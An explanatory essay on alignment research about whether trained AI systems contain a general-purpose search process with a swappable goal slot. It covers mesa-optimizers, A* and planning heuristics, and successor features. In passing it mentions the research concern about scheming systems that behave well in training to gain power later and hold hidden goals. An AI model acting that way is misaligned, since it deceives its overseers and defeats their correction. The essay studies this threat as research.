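# The retargetable general-purpose search hypothesis: would capable AI systems keep their goal separate from the machinery that pursues it?

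## The hypothesis and its four claims

The retargetable general-purpose search hypothesis is the conjecture that a sufficiently capable trained AI system will contain one reusable process for finding plans, and that this process will take its goal as an input. Someone could then change the goal without changing anything else in the system. The conjecture matters mainly to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because it bears on whether a system could hold a hidden goal and whether anyone could find and replace that goal.

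The best-known version comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) begins with a man called Benito, whose jobs over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, moderating debates online and working out which of several hundred applicants to hire on trial. He did most of these jobs only once, so he had little chance to practice, and by Wentworth's account he did them decently. People in general seem able to take a fairly arbitrary goal and figure out how to reach it.

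Wentworth infers that humans have some general-purpose capacity for solving problems, which includes gathering information, modeling the world, finding a promising plan, and carrying it out. He focuses on finding the plan, and uses "general-purpose search" to mean any process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The process need not solve every conceivable problem, but it must be retargetable, meaning that it can competently pursue a different goal when only the goal input changes. Route-planning software is a small example, since it can plan a route between any two points on its map without changes to its code.

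In route-planning software, a programmer has kept the destination separate from the code that finds the route. The hypothesis is that training will produce a similar separation in AI systems whose internal workings nobody designed.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

Engineers build modern AI systems from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. A network turns an input, such as a question or a camera image, into an output through a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov illustrates the limits on this kind of computation with a hypothetical case that allows at most 50 steps in series, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes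 of memory for intermediate results. Everything a network does in one forward pass has to fit within limits of this kind.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers train a network. Rather than setting the parameters by hand, they specify an objective function, which scores how well the network is doing, and a learning algorithm that improves the score. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats. For a system that acts in some environment, training produces a policy, which is a mapping from what the system observes to what it does.

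The training score depends mostly on outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples score about equally well, whatever they compute internally. A network trained to produce the path through one long maze could store every turn or contain a method for solving any maze, and its outputs for that maze would be the same. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that plays perfectly may contain no search.

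A network's goal can be as undetermined as how it works. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so distinguishing them would take a maze with blue doors.

However, training favors some mechanisms over others. The size of a network and the number of steps in a forward pass limit what it can compute. Gradient descent also moves by small adjustments, so it may never reach an excellent design if every route there passes through worse ones. Most arguments for and against the hypothesis are about biases of this kind, and they have been made with little direct knowledge of what networks learn. In November 2022, *Searching for Search* still described researchers as having "very little idea" of which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn.

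### From the General Problem Solver to the goal slot

Researchers have wanted to separate general methods from particular problems almost since AI began. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. The user described a problem as a starting state, a desired state and a set of permitted operations. The program compared the two states, chose an operation that would reduce the difference between them, and treated any obstacle to that operation as a smaller problem for the same procedure. The programmers had designed this procedure to be separate from the goal, so it could work on both logic proofs and puzzles.

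Neural networks raised the question of whether such an arrangement could arise without a programmer, and Hubinger and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for discussing it. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicitly represented internal objective. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no search, and its designer did the optimizing. A trained network that does run such a search is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being Greek for below, as "meta" is for above), and its objective may differ from the one the engineers used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical reasons why mesa-optimizers might appear in more advanced systems, but conceded that without a precise general definition of "optimizer" it would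 be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an objective inside the system, but that objective need not be replaceable. A network could have the pursuit of one objective built into every part of its search and still meet the definition.

Wentworth's contribution was to predict the swappable kind. In August 2022 he published *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which assumes that a trained system contains a retargetable search process and proposes to align the system by overwriting the target. Many readers took "search" to mean generating candidate plans and discarding the bad ones, and they doubted that training would ever favor something so inefficient. He replied in the post with Benito in it, arguing that training favors compact solutions, that one general search process is more compact than many special ones, and that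 a search able to call itself on subproblems must already accept new targets. If the architecture is expressive enough and the training environment varied enough, he saw a "relatively high chance" of a reusable search module that takes in an explicit objective.

The terms now used for this picture come from Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith observed that some writers talk as if a model had a "goal slot" and a cleanly separate "goal-achieving engine", so that changing the goal in the slot would smoothly redirect the engine to the new goal. He was describing an assumption in other people's arguments, and he called it a very open question how far the structure of real systems would match it.

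Not everyone who is very worried about misdirected AI accepts the assumption. Nate Soares holds that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, but in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* he says explicitly that he is not claiming a practical AI must be organized around a single objective with a slot to put it in.

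Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope challenged the hypothesis directly in February 2024. Their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes the argument that scheming is likely because so many different goals would lead to it. They thought this argument was appealing because people picture a slot that training fills with a goal more or less at random, and that goal then determines the system's behavior. In the section "Goal slots are expensive", they replied that training a whole network for its task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules, so there is little reason to expect a separate slot. Wentworth answered that this does not follow, because evolution also shaped whole organisms at once and they came out highly modular.

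### Four claims that can fail separately

Much of this dispute is hard to follow because "the hypothesis" bundles several claims together, and the people involved are often arguing about different ones. It helps to pull them apart:

1. The system searches internally. It works out a plan for the case in front of it, at least some of the time, instead of only producing responses that it learned in advance.
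2. One search process serves many problems, in place of a separate routine for each kind of task.
3. The target of that process is separable. It occupies an identifiable place, a goal slot, and a new target in that place redirects the process without any rebuilding of the machinery.
4. The system's own lasting final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, sits in that place.

A network that plays tic-tac-toe from stored rules does not search internally. A chess program searches, but only for chess moves, so it does not use one search process for many problems.

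Separability is a further claim, because a search process could be general across situations without being general across goals. It might handle many different situations while always working towards the same end, and over time its shortcuts could become so specialized to that end that it would be slow or incompetent at pursuing a different one. Separability can also occur without search. Engineers can train a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as an extra input and responds to it with learned habits, so a system's ability to switch goals on request does not show that it plans.

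The claim about the final goal is the most demanding of the four. Route-planning software has a separable target but no lasting goal, since the driver supplies a destination and the software discards it on arrival. An AI system could likewise contain an excellent retargetable planner that another part of the system points at different tasks. That other part would then matter more than the planner's current target, and it might be a collection of habits, with no single goal represented anywhere in the system.

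Benito's case is good evidence that people can plan and can use the same capacity for very different jobs. It also suggests that the target of human planning is easy to change, since an employer can change it with a sentence. But it isn't evidence about where Benito's own reasons for working are stored. Wentworth made a similar point about people in general in the discussion under his first post. He wrote that most people rarely make much use of the retargetable search and mostly "operate out of cache", and that a person whose search had one fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike a normal human. So the human example that motivates the hypothesis supports its weaker claims but gives little support to the claim about the final goal, on which the worry about hidden goals depends.

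### Where the participants stand

Vendrov argued in 2022 that gradient descent will tend not to select for internal search, because search uses computation and memory that a network with fixed amounts of both could use for a better policy. He later wrote in a comment under Wentworth's second post that the post had moved him "substantially" towards expecting search-like algorithms inside networks, although he still rejected the argument from compactness for machine learning at the time.

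Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks the systems that matter probably won't have retargetable search. He regards the hypothesis as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. He expects systems that are closely tuned to the domains they trained on, in which search plays a "more cursory role". By the end of his exchange with Wentworth under the August 2022 post, he accepted that a learned program could plausibly have the structure Wentworth described, but he still did not expect it.

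In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge treats the separation of planner, world model (the part that predicts what follows from actions) and goal as a matter of degree. In his view, complete separation makes a system more flexible but less efficient, because a system that has to be able to serve any goal must keep information its current goal doesn't need and forgo shortcuts that work for only one goal. He expects real systems, like humans, to fall short of complete separation.

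Belrose and Pope reject the separable target and argue that an inner objective, even if it existed, would tell us little about a system's behavior. They see talk of goals as a way to classify patterns of behavior. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. This system searches with an explicit objective, but "avoid lawsuits" may describe its behavior badly because that behavior depends so much on which plans the language model proposes.

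Carlsmith takes an intermediate position. He expects AI systems that match humans across diverse tasks to have a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", as humans do. But he is skeptical that humans have a clean goal slot, and he thinks even somewhat superhuman systems may act partly on local habits and impulses.

Wentworth's position has become narrower than many citations of his 2022 posts suggest. In the 2024 discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, he maintained that goal slots should emerge for the same reasons that neural networks generalize at all. But he also wrote there, with low confidence, that he was "pretty skeptical" that internal general-purpose search is compressive in current architectures. That is, he doubted it would give them the reduction in complexity that his own argument relies on. He did see some general-purpose search in the language models of that time, but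 in their written-out reasoning, where they imitate a person thinking aloud. This doubt was one reason he expected most of the catastrophic risk from AI to come from future architectures that differ in important ways from current ones. On that reading, the hypothesis is chiefly a forecast about systems that did not yet exist when he wrote, and failure to find a goal slot in a 2024 language model would be only weak evidence against it.

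## What counts as general-purpose search

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal and returns a plan, and he doesn't specify the steps in between. Many people who doubted that AI systems would search were thinking of one particular method, which he calls "babble and prune". A program using this method generates candidate solutions, discards the unpromising ones, and repeats in the hope of getting better ones.

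Generating whole plans and testing each one quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. If a plan consists of ten choices with ten options each, there are ten billion possible plans, and if only a few of them work, the program will usually run out of time before finding one. If it can settle the choices one at a time, it has only a hundred options to consider.

Wentworth uses a trip to the grocery store to show how people avoid the problem. The shopper has a full calendar and a dozen stores around town. Time is the tight constraint, so the shopper first looks for a free slot, which is a small search problem of its own. Location can wait, because there will probably be a store near wherever the shopper is. Frozen food has to get home before it melts, so a slot at the end of the day is better, and the shopper can then easily pick a store on the way home. The shopper reasons about two abstract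 features of the plan, time and place, and leaves the exact route and the space in the trunk for later, without ever comparing complete trips.

In the comments, Leon Lang asked whether a search still has to babble once it reaches the smallest subproblems. Finding the stores that are open, for example, requires going through a list of stores and checking them. He also recalled the chess champion Magnus Carlsen saying that he searches fairly exhaustively in some positions. Wentworth answered that babbling is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in reducing the big problem to small ones. A search can therefore test candidates at the last step and still owe most of its efficiency to that reduction.

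### A* on a small grid

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding the shortest route between two points. For each point n that it reaches, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic, a cheap estimate of the distance that remains from n to the target. Their sum f(n) is therefore an estimate of the length of the whole trip if it goes through n. The procedure is short:

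1. Put the start on a list of points to explore, with g = 0.
2. Take the point with the lowest f off the list. If it is the target, stop and trace the route back.
3. Otherwise look at each of its neighbors. If this is the shortest route to that neighbor so far, record the length as the neighbor's g and put the neighbor on the list.
4. Go back to step 2.

Here is a 5×5 grid, with each square named by its column and row. A wall (#) fills column 2 from row 0 to row 3, so the only way across is through (2,4). The start S is at (0,0), the first target T is at (4,4), and the second target U is at (4,0). Each move goes one square up, down, left or right.

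```
row 4    .  .  .  .  T
row 3    .  .  #  .  .
row 2    .  .  #  .  .
row 1    .  .  #  .  .
row 0    S  .  #  .  U
col      0  1  2  3  4
```

Here h is the distance to the target, ignoring walls, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross. At the start, g is 0 and h is 4 + 4 = 8, so f is 8. A* first steps to (1,0). The wall blocks (2,0), so it continues up column 1 to (1,4), then through (2,4) and (3,4) to (4,4), where g is 8. Each step on this route adds one to g and subtracts one from h, so f stays at 8. If A* breaks ties in favor of the square with the lower h, it explores 8 squares before it reaches the target. The wall doesn't make the route longer, so the estimate at the start was exactly right.

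If we change only the target, to (4,0), h at the start is 4, the number of steps to the target ignoring walls. The true distance is 12, because the route has to climb four rows to the gap and come down again on the other side. A* first heads straight for the target and runs into the wall. To the left of the wall, f is 4 in row 0, 6 in row 1, 8 in row 2 and 10 in row 3, so A* explores all eight of those squares before row 4, where f is 12. f then stays at 12 through the gap and down to the target. This time A* explores 15 of the 21 open squares before reaching the target.

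The search is "retargetable" because the same code found both routes with only the target changed. The program computes the heuristic from the target's coordinates, so the heuristic adapted to the new target, but it helped much less. A search can therefore stay correct for a new goal even when the heuristic that made it fast no longer works well.

The second route is still certain to be the shortest. Ignoring walls can't make a trip longer, so h never overestimates the remaining distance. When A* takes the target off the list with f = 12, every other square on the list has an f of at least 12, so no route through any of them can be shorter than 12.

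In both cases, A* found shortest routes to squares along the way, solving a smaller route-finding problem for each. It did not generate complete routes and compare them, which is why Wentworth uses A* to argue against the babble-and-prune picture of search.

### Heuristics that a program can find for itself

A person had to come up with the heuristic of ignoring the walls, and distance on a grid doesn't help with moderating an online debate. A system that needed a person to supply a heuristic for every new kind of job would not be very general. Wentworth's answer is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a heuristic for the full one. Ignoring the walls is a relaxation, and so is looking for a free slot in the calendar before considering anything else.

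Computer scientists automated one form of relaxation in the 1990s, for planning programs that accept problems from many domains, written in a formal language called STRIPS. In STRIPS, a state is a set of facts, and an action has three lists: the facts that must hold before it, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false (its delete list). For example, to drive a truck from Leeds to York, the truck must be in Leeds, and the action adds the fact that it is in York and deletes the fact that it is in Leeds. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, describe a planner called HSP that gets its heuristic by ignoring all the delete lists. In this relaxed problem, facts stay true once they become true, so a truck that has driven to York is also still in Leeds.

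Any plan that works in the real problem also works in the relaxed one, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan. Similarly, the grid distance with walls ignored is never longer than the shortest real path. But a program can drop the delete lists without information about whether the problem involves trucks or puzzles.

Finding the shortest relaxed plan is itself too hard to do quickly on large problems, so planners approximate its length. HSP estimates the number of steps for each goal separately and adds the estimates up. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) gives a small example where this overestimates. Two goals take one action each, and both actions need the same precondition, which takes one further action. HSP counts the shared action twice and estimates 4 steps, when 3 are enough. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, constructs an actual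 plan for the relaxed problem, though not necessarily the shortest, and gets 3.

These methods did well in competition. In the first round of the 1998 planning contest, HSP solved 82 of 140 problems and its three rivals solved 63 or 64 each, although HSP often took longer or produced longer plans. HSP came second in the second round, solving 9 of 15. FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 contest. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, reports that by 2004, 12 of the 13 competitors that did not aim for optimal plans used heuristics based on relaxed plans. Koehler and Torralba, in the university lecture slides *Planning, Part II*, call ignoring delete lists the most successful way of generating heuristics automatically. But Bonet and Geffner acknowledged that the best general planners of their time were still well behind programs built for a single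 puzzle such as Rubik's Cube.

So general-purpose search that generates its own heuristics exists. Vendrov, who had argued that training would not favor search, called such heuristic generators a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks. That may give them too much weight, because people wrote HSP and FF and also described each problem as neat lists of facts, which makes it easy to choose what to drop. A trained network would have to learn both the search and a way of representing problems. Lang doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction, since a system needs a good representation before it can tell which parts of a problem to leave out.

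### Why no search works on everything

Search is fast only when a problem has structure that the search can use. If a lock has a six-digit code and a wrong code gives no hint of how close it was, there is no constraint to relax and no subproblem to solve first, so any method needs about half a million tries on average.

Hoffmann and Nebel point out that planning is PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form. Roughly, this means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method solves every such problem quickly. FF does well because the problems people give it are mostly much easier than the worst case.

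Hoffmann later worked out which problems are easy in this way. He studied 30 standard test domains under an idealized heuristic, the exact length of the shortest relaxed plan. In 24 of them, the heuristic identifies every dead end (a state from which no plan reaches the goal). In 12 of those 24, FF's search time would grow only moderately with problem size if it had the idealized heuristic. For other domains, he constructed examples where these guarantees fail.

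"General-purpose" therefore has to mean good at a broad range of problems that share some structure. Wentworth accepts this. He asks only that the range be broad, ideally within some realistic environment, and leaves how broad to judgment.

### The dispute over the word

Vendrov uses "search" more narrowly than Wentworth does. He calls a program more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning one. He agrees that A* is a central example, but his reason is that it typically evaluates millions of possibilities on realistic problems. A person working on a hard problem might evaluate a few dozen and do the rest by abstraction and analogy, so Vendrov calls human problem-solving "not very search-like". He puts Gauss-Jordan elimination at the least search-like end because it solves simultaneous equations directly, without evaluating any candidates.

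This difference affects Vendrov's argument that training will not favor search because evaluating candidates uses computation and memory. Someone could accept that argument and still expect networks to contain what Wentworth calls search, provided it evaluates few candidates.

A system can also meet Vendrov's definition of search without meeting Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes a neural system that runs A* and builds a tree of explored points as it goes. It meets Vendrov's definition because it evaluates candidates. But its designers compiled its weights for one fixed graph with one start and one goal, so it can't take in a different problem, as Wentworth's definition requires.

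Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition is too wide because it seems to include the matrix calculation that fits a line to data. He would reserve "search" for processes that evaluate proposals, though he granted that a practiced problem-solver may need only one proposal before deciding it is good enough. Another commenter, TurnTrout, asked why Wentworth didn't call general-purpose search "planning". Wentworth wanted to keep the association with algorithms like A*, because he thinks those algorithms don't fit the babble-and-prune picture either.

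Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had already tried to split optimization into selection and control. He wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, which he thought covered only half of the subject. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on how good each one is, and commits only to its final output. A control process gets only one path through the world, so every decision along the way counts. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formula, without comparing alternatives. Demski found it odd that such a missile would have no goal by the 2019 definition.

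Demski looked for a sharp line between selection and control and did not find one. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He liked the idea that selection happens in advance and control happens in real time, but natural selection is a counterexample because it happens in real time, with real consequences. Selection and control can also contain each other. For example, a clever search has to decide which option to evaluate next, which is a control problem because every evaluation takes time. Demski came to suspect that the distinction might be between two ways of analyzing a system, but said he was still somewhat confused about it.

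Nora Belrose raised the issue again in the 2024 discussion of the essay she wrote with Pope, asking for a much more rigorous definition of search and calling many references to internal search "just incoherent". Wentworth replied that nobody understands general-purpose search well enough to define it rigorously by its mechanism. His working definition is behavioral. A system does general-purpose search if it can take in a representation of any problem from a fairly broad class, usually in a more or less fixed environment, and solve it. He added that lacking a formal definition doesn't mean being confused, since every science has gone through a stage without them.

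That is a reasonable defense of the concept, but a behavioral definition covers only what a system can do, and the hypothesis is about what goes on inside it. To connect the two, Wentworth also argues that large problems break into subproblems and that a system that solves them will tend to have an explicit search structure. Someone can accept that a system passes the behavioral test and still reject that argument.

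The lack of a mechanistic definition matters most to researchers who want to look inside networks. *Searching for Search* starts from the idea that picking one plan out of 2^N candidates takes N bits of optimization, and considers where those bits could come from. Testing candidates is one source, and recognizing patterns is another. Chess masters remember real positions well because they group pieces into familiar patterns, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A player can also look for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them. A network that searched this way would compare threats, so an investigator who looked inside it for a list of candidate moves might find nothing.

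The target could be just as hard to recognize. In A* it is a coordinate, and in many game-playing programs it is a function that scores positions. Nobody knows what form it would take in a search process a network had learned, or whether that process would resemble any algorithm people have written.

A 2024 follow-up, *Searching for Searching for Search*, tries to define search broadly enough to cover every case. It lists ten kinds of step that a search might use, including generating, eliminating, merging and splitting options. The resulting definition covers everything the author could think of, but it excludes so little that the author calls it "useless" for finding search in a network. The paper proposes looking instead for single steps, such as evaluating an option, which are easier to define. The author also doubts that most forms of search would involve a consistent objective. If they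 don't, finding the search might not reveal what the system is aiming at.

### Four test cases

Four simple systems show where the definitions disagree.

| System | Candidates evaluated | Selection or control | Broad class of goals in, plan out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None, or two | Control | No |
| Chess engine | Often tens of thousands per move | Control, with selection inside | Many positions, one kind of goal |
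| Lookup table | None | Control, if it chooses actions | Yes, if the table is large enough |
| Network that refines one plan | Few | Unclear | Depends on the goals it accepts |

A thermostat has a dial, so its target is easy to change, but it makes no plans. It therefore has a separable target without search. Even here, the number of candidates depends on how one describes the thermostat, because one could call it a search over two options, "up" and "down".

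A typical chess engine performs search by almost anyone's definition, but it is not general-purpose. A programmer might get it to play for a loss by changing the function that scores positions, but no such change would make it plan a trip to the grocery store. People disagree about whether systems without explicit lookahead perform search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, combines lookahead with a neural network that suggests moves. Vendrov expected that the network alone does no search, while a commenter under his post thought the network was one of the clearest cases of search in any current system.

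A lookup table stores an answer for every problem and only has to find the right entry at run time. Wentworth says his definition excludes methods that are specific to a small number of problems, but a large enough table would still pass a purely behavioral test. The small grid has 21 open squares, so a table of 420 routes would match A* on every pair of different squares. A table becomes impractical as the class of problems grows. There are more than 33 million ways to place walls on a 5×5 grid, and each would need its own set of routes. A system's behavior can therefore often rule out a lookup table if we also know a limit on the system's size.

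The network that refines one plan is the hardest of the four to classify, and it is probably the closest to what trained networks do. Each run through a network has a limited number of steps, so it can at best approximate an open-ended search. *Searching for Search* notes that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, seem to form a candidate answer in their early layers and refine it in later ones. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism by which a network playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, extends its plan step by step.

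By Vendrov's standard, such a network barely searches. He said this of a network that runs five steps of gradient descent internally, arguing that most of the optimizing happened in whatever set up the starting point. Demski's answer would depend on whether the network gets feedback on each version of the plan before it acts. Under Wentworth's definition, the answer depends on whether the network can take in a wide range of goals and still end up with a plan that works, regardless of the number of revisions. An investigator can test that by changing the goal.

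## When a goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it

A goal is separable from the rest of a system if someone can change one identifiable part, leave everything else alone, and get a system that pursues the new goal about as competently as it pursued the old one. The part can be an input, such as the destination in route-planning software, or something stored inside the system, such as a few numbers in a network. Watching a system reliably reach its goal can't show whether the goal is separable, because a system with the goal built into every part might behave the same way until someone tried to change it.

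To judge whether an altered system pursues its new goal "about as competently", it makes more sense to compare it with a similar system built or trained for that goal from the outset than to compare its results on the old and new goals, because some goals are harder than others. On the small grid, A* took 8 steps to reach the first target and 12 to reach the second, but 12 was the fewest possible.

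Most systems pass this test only to a degree. They differ, for example, in how small a part has to change to give the system a new goal. Retraining a whole network can change its goal, but if every parameter changes, the result is closer to a new system than to the old one with a new goal.

Systems also differ in the range of goals they can be given. Suppose a programmer joins two finished programs, one for chess and one for checkers, with a switch between them. The switch is as local as a part can be, and flipping it makes the system no less competent, but it selects between only two goals, and someone had to prepare the system for both. A goal slot of the kind Wentworth predicts would accept a broad class of goals, including many that never came up in training.

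Finally, a system may lose only part of its competence when its goal is changed. It might pursue the new goal inefficiently, or do well only after further training. A claim that a system has a goal slot therefore means little until we know how small the slot is, which goals it accepts and how well the system performs with them.

### Built for any goal, or able to switch goals

People who work on AI alignment often say that intelligence and goals are "orthogonal", meaning that almost any goal could go with almost any level of intelligence. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers could build a capable system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating.

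Suppose engineers train one network to collect apples and another to collect pears, and both do it very well. Their success supports orthogonality in design, but it gives no reason to think that a small edit would make the apple collector gather pears. As Millidge points out, a policy learned for one reward may perform very badly on another. A network trained from start to finish on one reward may also have learned only what mattered for that reward, so the apple collector might have no information about where pears grow.

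Only orthogonality at runtime requires anything like a goal slot. Some commenters under the essay objected that the orthogonality thesis had always been about design, and was only the claim that intelligence need not come with any particular goal. Millidge accepted that he needed a better name and suggested "well factoredness". The objection is fair, and it matters here because people sometimes treat the thesis as support for a goal slot. Someone can believe that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal and still expect that goal to be spread throughout the system.

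### Search and separability come apart

Since a system can search or not, and its goal can be separable or not, there are four combinations:

| | Separable goal | Goal not separable |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches** | Planner with a swappable reward function | Chess program that learned only to win |
| **Does not search** | Goal-conditioned policy | Reflex |

Millidge calls the planner's design fully factored. An engineer can replace its reward function, which scores the predicted results of each plan, and the world model and planning algorithm will work as before.

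A chess program can search just as hard without having a separable goal. Engineers can edit a hand-written scoring function, but suppose a program has learned by playing against itself, and uses one network both to estimate its chance of winning from a position and to suggest which moves to examine. To make it lose as quickly as possible, reversing the sign of the estimates wouldn't be enough. The network would still suggest strong moves, so the program would spend much of its search on moves that no longer help. The estimates would also be misleading, because they predict what happens if both sides keep playing to win. If the new goal were to keep both bishops until move 40, reversing the sign wouldn't help at all, because nothing in the program estimates the chance of that.

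A reflex involves neither search nor a separable goal. When something touches the eye, the eyelid closes. This protects the eye, but no part of the circuit represents that aim, and making the eyelid serve another purpose would mean rewiring the circuit.

The goal-conditioned policy is the most important of the four for the hypothesis, because it is easy to mistake for a planner. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Many such systems learn a value function V(s), which estimates how much reward the system can expect in the long run from a state s. If the estimates are good, the system can act well by always moving to the neighboring state with the highest estimated value, without planning a route. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues added the goal as a second input in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015). Their network estimates V(s, g), the value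 of state s to a system whose goal is g.

To train it, they made a table of values with one row for each state and one column for each goal. They compressed the table into a short list of numbers for every state and another for every goal, then trained networks to produce these lists. Multiplying a state's list by a goal's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the estimated value. Changing the goal therefore changes only the goal's list, and the calculation stays the same.

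Schaul and colleagues scored behavior on a scale from 0 for random movement to 100% for the best possible behavior. They trained a network on a random half of the possible goals in a single room with lava, and it did usefully well on the other half. They then trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested it on goals in the fourth. It scored about 24%, so it was clearly heading for the new goals, but a purpose-built system would have done far better. The networks could pursue a wide range of goals in familiar territory but were much less competent outside it.

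The result also depends on whether the test allows relearning. In a three-room version of the lava world, a network trained on other goals did well on new ones after about 1,000 further samples, while a network starting from scratch needed about 100,000. With no relearning allowed, the first network failed on the new goals, but most of what it had learned was evidently reusable.

Schaul and colleagues supplied the goal input themselves and trained on many goals, so their results don't show whether a network without a goal input would learn to represent its goal separately. They do show that a system can pursue goals it never trained on, and can do so without searching for a plan.

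### Changing a goal by changing two numbers

Another method makes this easier to see, because the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Peter Dayan introduced the underlying idea in 1993, and Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalized it. They start by writing the reward at each step as a weighted sum,

r = φ · w

where φ is a list of features of what just happened, such as "found food" and "found water", and w is a list of weights for how much each feature is worth. The long-run value of taking action a in state s is the expected sum of all later rewards, with each reward shrunk by a further factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. Since w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum:

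Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The list ψ(s, a) of "successor features" predicts how much of each feature will follow if the agent takes action a and then behaves as usual. The agent can learn ψ by ordinary reinforcement learning, treating each feature as if it were a reward. All the information about what leads to what is in ψ, separate from the information about what is worth having, which is all in w.

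Suppose an animal stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to a room with food and the right corridor leads to a room with water, so ψ(left) = (1, 0) and ψ(right) = (0, 1). The animal is hungry, and w = (5, 2). Then

Q(left) = 1×5 + 0×2 = 5
Q(right) = 0×5 + 1×2 = 2

and it goes left. Later it is thirsty, and w = (2, 5). Now Q(left) is 2 and Q(right) is 5, so it goes right. Two numbers changed, and the choice flipped with no search, since the animal had already stored what each corridor leads to. By the intervention test, w is an excellent goal slot for any mixture of food and water.

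Barreto and colleagues use hunger and thirst as an example of a changing w. The two numbers in w are only a current target, like the destination in route-planning software. The animal's lasting tendency to want food when hungry lies in whatever sets those numbers.

Now suppose someone reroutes the left corridor to the water room. The true ψ(left) is (0, 1), but the stored one is still (1, 0), so the hungry animal goes left for food worth 5 and finds water worth 2. If the right corridor now leads to the food, the animal takes the wrong corridor whether it is hungry or thirsty until it relearns ψ, whereas a planner with a map would only have to correct the map.

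Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, tested this weakness in simulated mazes, using Dayan's original version, where the features are simply the places the agent will visit. The value of every place is then

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r

where r lists the reward at each place, I is the identity matrix, and T gives the probability of moving from each place to each other place in one step. The agent stores the whole sum in brackets. The rewards are outside the brackets, so the agent can swap them freely. But T depends on the layout of the maze and on the agent's own habits of movement, so a change in either can make the stored sum wrong.

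In one simulation, an agent explored a maze without rewards, then was repeatedly placed in one spot and learned that it now held a reward. On its first try from the start, the agent took the shortest path there. In another simulation, a barrier blocked the path the agent had learned. The agent encountered the barrier only from the place next to it, and when returned to the start, it headed for the barrier again. An agent that planned with a one-step map took the detour.

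The last test is the most informative about goals because only the rewards in the maze changed. The agent had learned to walk from two starting points to a reward, which meant moving away from one corner. A larger reward then appeared in that corner. Even an agent that recalculated its predictions from a one-step map kept going to the smaller reward, because the predictions were still based on how it had moved before. So a stored prediction can fail on a new goal when the goal requires very different behavior. Russek and colleagues fixed this by letting the agent replay 10,000 remembered moves and update its predictions as if it had chosen the best action each time. The agent then didn't need to search when choosing a move, but it had done a lot of extra computation beforehand.

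Barreto and colleagues reduced the problem in a different way, with an agent that stores successor features for several policies. When w changes, the agent evaluates each policy under the new weights and takes the action that has the highest estimated value under any of them. If the stored values are exact, the agent does at least as well as the best stored policy, and it can do better by combining them, for example by following different policies in different places. But it still depends on having learned some policies that suit the new goal.

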